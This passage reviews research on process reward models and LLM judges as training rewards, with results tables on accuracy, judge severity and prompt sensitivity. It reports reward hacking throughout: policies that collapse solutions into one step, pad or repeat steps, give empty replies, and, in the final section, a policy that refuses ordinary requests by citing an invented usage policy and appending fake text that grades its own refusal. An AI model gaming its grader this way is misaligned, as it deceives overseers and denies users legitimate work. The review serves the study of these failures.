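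Training with the minimum could still go wrong, because the policy's update also depends on the baseline, the amount the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Cheng and colleagues first subtracted the average step reward of the group's other solutions at every step, so if two solutions had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more. Their code used blank lines to separate steps, and the policy learned to leave them out and write each solution as a single step. In the example they print, it worked out the median of a triangle this way and got √545 instead of 30. They fixed the problem by using a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

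Rahman and colleagues ran into the same problem with a formula from an earlier method, TANGO, and their policy collapsed to one-step solutions. In a solution with K steps, the formula gives each correct step 1/K and each incorrect one −1/K. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from every step reward, rescales, and then credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. If the mean is 0.1, the first step of a correct five-step solution gets 5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.5 before rescaling, and the last gets 0.1. If the policy puts the whole solution into one step, every part of it gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

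A reward that used the share of correct steps pushed the other way:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where k of the n steps are correct and y is the final verdict (1 or 0). A solution with one faulty step in five earns 0.32 from the first term. Splitting the sound steps until there are ten raises that to 0.36. The difference is small, but when all the solutions in a group receive the same verdict, nothing else separates them and GRPO's rescaling magnifies it.

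Training rewards rose steadily under this formula, and so did the number of steps. The policy solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at iteration 80 and in 39 at iteration 270, with the same answer of 70 both times. One part of the solution grew from two steps to nine.

The remaining formula, Selective Advantage, combines the step verdicts with the outcome. It rewards steps marked correct when a solution does better than the group average, penalizes steps marked incorrect when it does worse, and gives all other steps zero. This keeps GRPO from penalizing sound steps in failed solutions.

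The reward failed because of both its formula and the PRM that graded the steps. The number of steps grew without limit, and the PRM found few errors in the very long solutions, so the formula barely penalized the bad ones. Rahman and colleagues observed this in runs without a penalty on the number of steps, and they propose adding one.

### Accuracy once the exploits are blocked

With these repairs, training on a PRM can work about as well as training on right answers, at least for a while. Cheng and colleagues report average accuracy on five test sets:

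| Policy | Before training | Answer key only | PRM only | PRM, plus answers to a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM runs also needed only about 30% as many iterations as the answer-key run to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems, which is roughly what credit assignment theory would predict.

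However, the table shows the best checkpoint from each run. For the PRM-only runs, that checkpoint was saved before the policy started outputting birthday wishes. A developer can find it by testing accuracy against known answers, but on a task without an answer key, a developer who relied on the PRM's score would choose one of the broken checkpoints.

Almost all of the 53.3% run's lead over the answer-key run comes from AMC 2023, a test set of only 40 problems, where the two runs scored 82.5% and 60.0%. On the other four test sets, they average 46.0% and 45.3%.

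Rahman and colleagues obtained a larger gain without using an answer key in the reward. Their fine-tuned policy averaged 34.5% on six test sets before reinforcement learning, 43.9% after training with rewards for correct answers, and 47.4% after training with rewards based on PRM-CoT's verdicts and the format check. The PRM-CoT run also beat the answer-key run on every test set when they averaged 16 sampled answers per problem, so its lead does not depend on one lucky attempt. Random rewards produced no improvement, so the gains did not come from training regardless of the reward.

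This is the best result among these experiments for a reward that came only from a learned grader. It is odd evidence for process rewards, though, because the policy received a single number per solution, and the PRM's judgements of the steps mattered only by influencing its verdict. The result therefore supports having a grader reason through each step before it decides, but does not show that the policy needs a reward for each step.

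A comparison of the three graders on three of the test sets, using the same kind of reward, points the same way:

| Grader | ProcessBench F1 | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | – | 33.5% |
| PRM without explanations | 67.5 | 34.0% |
| PRM-CoT | 65.7 | 41.1% |

The PRM that was slightly better at finding errors was a much worse training signal, barely better than the ORM. Of the three reward formulas that used PRM-CoT's step verdicts directly, Selective Advantage raised accuracy to 44.0%, the TANGO formula made no difference (41.2%), and the share of correct steps lowered it. So step-level credit can raise accuracy beyond what the verdict alone achieves, but only one of the three formulas did so.

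### What right answers repair

Checking some final answers seems like an easy way to prevent replies such as "Thank you." In the mixed runs by Cheng and colleagues, the policy could earn an extra 1 for a right answer on about 800 problems, while the other 7,200 had only the PRM's reward. This was enough to keep training stable when it used the minimum. The policy presumably can't tell which problems carry the extra reward, so giving an empty reply to any problem risks losing that reward.

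Adding a reward for correct answers does not fix a bad formula for combining step scores. When the scores were summed, the run with both rewards collapsed at iteration 25, the same iteration as the run without the answer reward. Ten steps that score 0.9 each add up to 9, so a bonus of 1 for correct answers on a tenth of the problems is unlikely to change which responses get the highest reward.

Answer checks can also miss bad solutions. In another mixed run, with the PRM's rewards doubled, training collapsed at iteration 365. A few iterations earlier, the policy had started to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, the PRM did not penalize them, and five updates later the policy was ruined. Cheng and colleagues tried counting such solutions as wrong, using a filter that detects repeated text, but the policy learned to repeat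 itself in near-synonyms.

PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, trains an outcome grader on whether final answers are right, but builds the grader so that it also gives a value for any partial solution. This lets PRIME score individual steps without step labels. The reward is a log-ratio that compares how probable the text is under the trained grader and under a reference model. As Rahman and colleagues describe it, PRIME trains the grader alongside the policy, which should make it harder for the policy to move beyond what the grader can judge reliably. The method needs an answer key for its training problems.

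PRIME's results look solid but not clearly better than those from training with answer-key rewards alone. Cheng and colleagues list PRIME's model at 48.9% on their five test sets, against 48.3% for their own answer-key run. Rahman and colleagues list it at 43.6% on six test sets, against 43.9% for their answer-key run. All these models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the training data and settings differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of PRIME's implicit step rewards.

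### A PRM that lasted longer

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* challenges the view that a policy trained only on a PRM will always end up exploiting it. The unsupervised PRM learns from the probabilities that an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution. These probabilities measure the plausibility of any guess about where the first error is. The method scores about 13 solutions together, so that the chat model can use the earlier ones as examples, and trains the PRM to make guesses that are plausible as a set.

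As a control, the team trained a second PRM from the same chat model on the same solutions, this time with the human labels from PRM800K. They then put both into Cheng's training method, with three runs for each combination of policy and reward. Averaged over three test sets, the policies' accuracy was:

| Policy | Answer key only | Unsupervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM + some answers | Human-label PRM | Human-label PRM + some answers |
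|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6%* | 48.2%* | collapsed | 47.2%* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | 54.1% | collapsed | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.8%* | 46.5%* |

An asterisk means reward hacking ruined at least one run before it finished, so the figure comes from the last usable checkpoint. "Collapsed" means reward hacking began so early that no policy was worth testing.

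Both mathematics models completed all 532 iterations on the unsupervised PRM's scores alone, with no sign of reward hacking. With the PRM trained on human labels, training lasted fewer than 50 iterations for the larger model and several hundred for the smaller. Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited both PRMs. It was writing empty or senseless replies by about iteration 30 with the human-label PRM. With the unsupervised PRM, it took much longer to exploit the scores and stayed closer to the starting policy, but it ended up writing a single step of reasoning and stopping.

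The table also weakens the case for mixing in a few right answers. Every policy trained on the human-label PRM hacked its reward, even when right answers were supplied for a tenth of the data, although Cheng and colleagues had found training with the same mixture stable. The learning rate doesn't explain the difference, since both teams used the same one for mixed runs. The PRMs differed in size, base model and training, so perhaps a small share of right answers stabilizes training only if the PRM is already fairly robust.

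Nobody has yet explained why the unsupervised PRM is more robust. Better error detection is unlikely to be the reason, because its F1 on ProcessBench averages only about 48. Cheng's PRM scores 57.5, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B exploited it at iteration 270. The Qwen PRM scores 73.5, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy exploited it in under 100 iterations. These three runs differ in too many ways to establish a trend, although the unsupervised PRM remained robust at twice the learning rate that Cheng and colleagues used for PRM-only training.

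The comparison between the unsupervised PRM and its counterpart trained on human labels is much cleaner. When each PRM chose the best of eight solutions to each problem on the same three test sets, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% and the human-label PRM averaged 60.0%. A developer could not have predicted from these scores that one of the PRMs would ruin a policy within 50 iterations.

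## Measurement studies: how LLM judges' scores differ from human raters' scores

Essays, unlike mathematics problems, have no answer key to show when a grader is wrong. Researchers therefore compare an LLM judge's scores with those of human raters, who also make mistakes and disagree with each other. The result depends heavily on the measure of agreement, because a judge can rank essays much as human raters do and still give nearly all of them lower scores.

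### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a teacher and three judges score the same five essays from 0 to 10.

| Rater | Scores for essays 1 to 5 | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Mean absolute error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | – | – | – | – |
| Judge A | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.0 | −2 |
| Judge B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Judge C | 4, 2, 6, 10, 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0 |

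Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ignores a constant gap between them and any difference in spread, so Judges A and B both get a perfect 1. Severity is the judge's average score minus the teacher's, and by this measure Judge A is two points too harsh. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the teacher's, whatever its direction.

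Quadratically weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement. If the teacher gives essay i the score hᵢ and the judge gives it jᵢ, then over n essays

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - j_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_k (h_i - j_k)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared gap between the two scores for the same essay. The denominator is the average squared gap expected after randomly shuffling the judge's scores. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

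All three judges have a kappa of 0.80, but for different reasons. Judge A is too harsh, Judge B compresses the scale, and Judge C puts two pairs of essays in the wrong order. If the five essays were a GRPO group, Judge A's and Judge B's scores would produce the same advantages as the teacher's, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Only Judge C's errors would distort the policy's training. Kappa is therefore of little use for assessing a judge as a training signal unless the study also reports the other measures.

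### Severity in essay scoring

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on the exam's five criteria, which are worth up to 200 points each. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, although nobody else confirmed when. The paper, by an independent researcher, is still a preprint.

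These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Severity (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge of the 12. Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays slightly more like the human raters than Llama did, but scored them 219 points lower on average. All 12 judges' correlations with the human raters were between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would learn almost nothing about its severity.

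The websites' standard may be too generous or too harsh, so the zero point is uncertain. This uncertainty does not affect the 219-point spread, which compares the judges with each other.

Trained human raters' average scores differ much less than LLM judges' do. Sunkavalli also had 11 of the judges score 1,400 English school essays from the ASAP collection, each already marked by two trained raters. On each of the four essay sets, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the set. Every judge was harsher than the human raters on every set. The judges had to answer in at most 100 tokens, with no room to reason first, so these figures may not apply to judges that write a critique before scoring.

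Subtracting a judge's average error, estimated from essays that people have scored, corrects for its severity. With 100 such essays, this lowered the judges' typical (root-mean-square) error on other ENEM essays from 191 points to 160. Rescaling the spread of their scores as well lowered it to 154. Both corrections change only the scale of the scores, so each judge still ranks the essays in the same order.

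The remaining error is large enough to change which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600 and no correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's. Correcting Nova Lite's average error lowered this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed on its score despite failing on the human one.

In GRPO, a constant error in severity cancels out if the same judge scores the whole group. The error can still mislead a developer who tracks the average score over a long run. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so upgrading the judge halfway through a run could make the policy look suddenly worse.

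### How much of the compression comes from the judges

Severity also seemed to vary with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. The 12 judges scored the whole collection an average of 88 points below the human scores, so general severity explains part of the 216-point gap. The 278-point difference between the weakest and strongest fifths suggests that the judges also compressed the range of scores.

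But Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the human scores, which contain errors. Regression toward the mean would therefore make even a perfect judge's scores look somewhat compressed. The top fifth of essays by human score includes some that the human rater overrated, and an accurate judge would score those lower.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so if they were normally distributed, the top fifth would average about 500 points more than the bottom fifth. Trained raters' scores for the ASAP essays correlate at 0.62 to 0.77, so suppose the ENEM scores have a reliability of 0.7. The true difference in quality would then be about 350 points, and a perfect judge would appear to compress the scale by about 150 points, over half of the observed 278. If the reliability were only 0.45, regression to the mean would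 explain all of the compression.

ENEM has only one human score per essay, so its data can't settle the question. Sunkavalli therefore used the ASAP essays, sorting them by the first rater's scores and comparing the judges with the second rater. The second rater's errors didn't affect the sorting, so regression to the mean affects the judges' scores and the second rater's scores equally. A negative slope in the table below means the judges became harsher, relative to the second rater, as the essays got better.

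| ASAP essay set | Average severity (share of score range) | Median slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24% | −0.72 on a 5-point range | compression, all 11 judges |
| 2 | −14% | – | no compression |
| 7 | −31% | −3.28 on a 12-point range | compression, all 11 judges |
| 8 | −8% | +2.04 on a 25-point range | the reverse |

So judges compress the scale on some tasks, but the ENEM figures are upper limits. Compression appeared on the two sets where the judges were harshest, so harshness may be another cause. A harsh judge can take many points off a strong essay but few off a weak essay, which is already near the bottom of the scale. Sunkavalli did not plan this analysis in advance or test that explanation.

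### Extreme scores in a clinical test

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, 2026) looked for the same tendency in how models score the Clock Drawing Test, which helps doctors screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The team had GPT-5 and three other models score 597 drawings, about 100 at each clinician score.

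GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, but it did badly at both ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, and a 5 to only 22 of them. A separate set of drawings from Thailand showed a similar pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet pulled scores toward the middle even more than GPT-5 did.

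This study also selected cases by their human scores, so regression to the mean could again explain part of the effect. As a control, the team trained a vision model on other human-scored drawings. Its errors moved a drawing towards the middle of the scale in 25.6% of cases, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference of about eight percentage points is a better estimate of GPT-5's bias than the full 34%, but it may still be too high, because GPT-5 made larger errors overall and any error on a 0 or a 5 has to go towards the middle.

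A more serious problem is that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, more than it gave to those they had scored 5. Stretching the scale would not help here, because a 5 from GPT-5 hardly distinguishes the two groups. Additional information in the prompt did help:

| Prompt | Correct when people gave 0 | Correct when people gave 5 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
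| Rubric and 30 scored drawings | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Rubric without clinical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to current models, because no prompt removed it. The wide range in the third column suggests that the prompt still has a large influence. Examples helped much less at the bottom of the scale, where an inflated score could hide severe impairment.

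### Changes to the scoring prompt

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the answers the same and changed only the layout of the scoring prompt. They listed the levels of a five-point rubric in a different order, or replaced the digits 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals. These are the results for two of their five judges on 2,780 answers with human scores (the correlation is between ranks):

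| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.57 | – | 0.51 |
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 24% | 0.58 | 46% | 0.52 |
| Levels in random order | 23% | 0.59 | 35% | 0.48 |
| Letter grades | 18% | 0.56 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 0.58 | 33% | 0.48 |

Listing the levels in reverse order changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, mostly by one point, but the correlation between its scores and human raters' scores rose slightly. Li and colleagues did not report how many scores change when the same prompt is run twice, so some of these changes may be variation between runs.

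They recommend unconventional formats, such as listing the levels in reverse or using letter grades. The evidence for this is weak, because the gains are small and differ between models. New labels also add no information about the answer, and at most change how the judge uses the scale.

A reference answer adds information. Showing GPT-4o a reference answer worth full marks changed 46% of its scores. With that answer and a majority vote over three runs, the correlation between its scores and human raters' scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60. The reference answer needs to be good, because when it was worth fewer than five points, several judges tended to give the answer they were grading a similar score.

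The wording of the rubric can also change which judges are harshest. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity (a rank correlation of 0.89), but paraphrasing the English rubric changed the order much more (0.56). A training run normally keeps one prompt throughout, so the wording would help determine which errors the policy can exploit rather than add noise to the reward.

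### Pairs with one right answer

A pairwise judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. If the judge always picks the first answer, its two verdicts cancel out. Swapping removes the effect of position, but it doesn't help the judge find the better answer, and it doubles the number of judge calls.

*JudgeBench* uses this procedure on 350 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, which keeps their style similar and stops a judge from favouring its own writing over another model's. The benchmark therefore tests whether a judge can recognise a right answer without much help from style, but not how often judges prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one.

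| Judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (a reward model) | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o, writing its own answer first | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 50.9% |
| PandaLM (fine-tuned as a judge) | 13.1% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better. The benchmark treats 50% as the score for random guessing, but it counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random would pick the right answer both times in only 25% of pairs. GPT-4o's 50.9% is better than guessing, though still poor. PandaLM's 13.1% must come largely from ties or from verdicts that changed with the order.

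GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged pairs of answers about as accurately as they solved the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The results varied by subject. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged better than it solved (75.0% against 58.9%), while in programming Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. On hard questions, a judge that is no stronger than the policy may therefore provide little useful training signal.

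The problem may be worse when a model judges its own answers. On a second set of pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while the four other judges' accuracy fell by only 1 to 7 points. Claude wrote both answers in each pair, so self-preference doesn't explain the drop. The result suggests that Claude had trouble detecting its own mistakes, which would be a serious weakness if a developer used one copy of a model to judge another during training.

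### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge with only two possible verdicts can often be right by luck. If it finds the real difference between two answers in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest, it will be right in 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be guesses.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' written critiques with human critiques of the same pairs of responses. In one example, a judge correctly prefers the first of two explanations of the French Revolution. The judge says that both are factually correct and the first is better structured, whereas the human rater prefers the first because the second contains historical errors. A policy trained with such a judge could earn higher rewards by structuring its answers better without making them more accurate.

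When the judges reached the right verdict, their critiques were unsound in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. A critique counted as unsound if it differed too much from the human critique, as measured by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures may be too high, because a critique that identified a genuine flaw the human had missed would also count as unsound. Wang and colleagues checked the method on 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. The version that compared only the main points agreed with their labels 92% of the time.

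One remedy is to train the judge on people's reasons as well as their verdicts. The judge gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict, plus a bonus if its critique makes similar main points to the human critique, but no reward for a wrong verdict, whatever its critique says. Two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters did better after this training than after training on verdicts alone.

This adds information that verdicts lack. But when the bonus depended only on the share of the human's points that the critique covered, training tended to produce reward hacking. A judge can raise that share by listing many criticisms, so the team used a measure that also penalises irrelevant criticisms.

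### Expected scores and training on distance

A judge's single-digit score discards some of what the model has computed. Before writing the digit, the model assigns a probability to each possible one. The expected score is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,\pi(k \mid x, c)$$

Here x is the prompt and c is the reasoning the judge has written so far. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another answer the same scores with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 7.05. In a GRPO group, using the expected scores turns a tie into a difference that the policy can learn from, although dividing by the spread of the group's scores could also magnify that difference when it is only noise.

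The method recovers information from the judge without further training, but developers need access to the token probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *REAL* that it improved correlation with reference scores only slightly. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation rose from 0.591 to 0.607 for Prometheus 2, an open judge with 7 billion parameters, and from 0.436 to 0.437 for an untrained Qwen3-8B.

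Training the judge made a much larger difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a judge only for giving exactly the right score, so when the right score is 5, a 4 earns no more than a 1. *REAL* instead penalises the squared distance between the expected score and the reference score y\*. It adds a second term for the probability of the reference score, with an adjustable weight λ:

$$r = -(\hat{y} - y^*)^2 + \lambda \log \pi(y^* \mid x, c)$$

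The table gives the average correlation with the reference scores on the same four benchmarks. All the figures use expected scores.

| Judge | Before specialised training | Supervised training on distance | Reinforcement learning, exact matches only | *REAL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.521 | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.437 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.527 | 0.626 | not tested | 0.710 |

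Shifting or stretching the judge's scores would not change their correlation with the reference scores, so a higher correlation means that the judge's scores carry more information about the reference scores. But GPT-4 supplied some of the reference scores, so part of the gain may be better agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

The paper also proves that the prediction with the smallest expected squared error has the highest possible correlation. But training on squared error compresses scores, so a more accurate judge may still give few scores near the ends of the scale.

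### Separate graders and panels

Dividing up the task can also improve a judge's scores. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) had five copies of a model each grade one aspect of an essay, such as organisation or grammar. A further call to the model then produced an overall score from their scores and comments. On 48 published sample essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, this raised weighted kappa for all four models they tried. Gemma 3 12B gained the most, from 0.680 to 0.813, and Llama 3.3 70B the least, from 0.689 to 0.711.

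Kappa alone doesn't show whether the model ranked the essays better or only used the scale better. Part of the gain may come from better use of the scale, because the scores for separate aspects bunched in the middle, and averaging them gave a lower kappa than letting the model choose the overall score. The prompts for the overall score and for the argument also told the model that length matters and that a good essay has at least three or four paragraphs, while the single grader's prompt did not mention length.

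There is better evidence that separate calls make the individual scores more informative. When one call scores every criterion, a general impression of the essay tends to affect all the scores, which researchers call a halo effect. When Sunkavalli had six judges score each ENEM criterion in a separate call, the median correlation between criteria, after allowing for the essay's overall quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

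Jordan and colleagues also asked o4-mini to compare the models' feedback on the essays with human feedback. It rated the feedback from Gemma 3 12B under *MAGIC* as more helpful than the human feedback every time. For 12 pairs, the average kappa between o4-mini's choices and the team's own was 0.14, compared with 0.58 between two human annotators. The team concludes that LLMs prefer feedback written by LLMs.

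The test is too small to establish this. The *MAGIC* feedback was also longer, averaging 238 words against 198, so o4-mini may have preferred it for its length. When a judge always picks the same side, its kappa is zero even if people usually agree with it. The result also would not show self-preference in the strict sense, because o4-mini did not write the feedback.

Averaging scores from different judges can cancel out errors that are peculiar to one of them. Sunkavalli's variance figures imply that two judges' scores for the ENEM essays correlate at about 0.77, while a single judge's scores correlate with the human scores at about 0.52. If each judge's peculiar errors are unrelated to the human scores, a rough estimate is that averaging three judges would raise the correlation with human scores to about 0.56, and averaging all 12 to about 0.58. The averaged scores would still be about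 88 points too harsh, so they would need the same correction for severity as a single judge's scores.

Running the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Averaging ten runs of the *REAL* judge raised its correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681.

The judges agree with each other much more than with the human scores, which could mean that they share errors. Noise in the human scores could also explain the gap, but only if the reliability of those scores were about 0.35, far below that of the trained ASAP raters. Adding more judges does not remove shared errors, and a policy trained on the panel's average score could still learn to exploit them.

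## Training experiments with LLM judges

An LLM judge's scores nearly always rise when a policy trains on them, so they can't show whether the policy's outputs have improved. The experiments below checked the outputs with human readers, other LLM judges, or an answer key that the training judge never saw. Answer keys give the clearest results, but they exist only for questions where developers least need a judge.

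### Checked by the same judge and a few readers

A post on the web forum LessWrong, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT 4.1*, describes a small experiment that used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write jokes, with GPT-4.1's scores as the reward. At first GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-8B soon did little but repeat classic jokes.

The author then gave GPT-4.1 a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality. The reward rose as the policy learned to write absurd jokes, often with a bonus joke at the end. GPT-4.1 gave one of these 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. The run's highest-scoring joke got 20 points, but the author didn't find it funny.

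In the next prompt, the author asked GPT-4.1 for only a humour score but told it to consider originality. The reward rose again, and the best jokes got 9 out of 10. GPT-4.1 seemed to rate jokes about people swindled by the devil very highly, so the author resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. The eventual winner was absurd too, although the author had not asked for absurdity in any prompt.

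Using Claude as a second judge would not have settled whether the joke was funny, because its scores varied. Claude gave the joke a 6 out of 10 when one reader first asked, then a 3 after the reader warned that some jokes would be bad and asked for honesty. Another reader tried the same approach, and Claude called the joke disjointed but gave it a 7.

The evidence that these jokes are bad is the opinion of the author and a few readers, who knew where the jokes came from. Judged by GPT-4.1's scores alone, both later runs succeeded.

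### Checked by the judge that supplied the training data

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring provides a better reward than one that scores immediately. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a strong model's scores as the ground truth. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples after filtering.

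The team then trained Qwen3 models to imitate these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce both the gold judge's written reasoning and its scores. The team then trained them with GRPO, rewarding scores close to the gold judge's. An exact match earned 1, and a score three points off earned 1 − 3²/9², or about 0.89.

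Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct were trained as policies on these judges' scores. Training used GRPO, with eight sampled answers per instruction, and ran for up to 1,200 updates on about 117,000 instructions that the judges had not trained on. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to another 1,000 instructions.

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended in reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell, much as in Gao's overoptimisation curves. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent reward hacking, and neither did a penalty on KL divergence.

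The gold judge's scores for policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak, and policies trained with it eventually got worse. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples, as Krippendorff's alpha times 100 (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

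| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | similar reward hacking |
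| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | similar reward hacking |

Agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers poorly predicted the results of training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but still failed when used for training. The two versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge differed in agreement by less than one point, but only the one trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning led to high scores from the gold judge.

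The gold judge wrote the rubrics in the second row, one for each instruction. They raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, but after training the gain was only two points.

Longer reasoning helped more. The team trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on shorter reasoning from the gold judge. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse reward hacking than one that wrote about 200. On average, both led to lower gold scores than the standard version, which wrote about 980 tokens.

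### High scores for refusing the task

The gold judge's scores rose late in training because the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests in a way that scored well. Its replies cited an invented usage policy that forbade the request, then added text that appeared to come after the end of the reply and assessed the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. In the example they print, the user asked for an essay on habits for success, and the gold judge gave the refusal a 9.

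The judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulation, because the team had seen similar tricks in a pilot study. They rewrote the prompt to target this strategy and added more rules to the system message, but the gold judge still did not detect it.

The same policy did well on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. It scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

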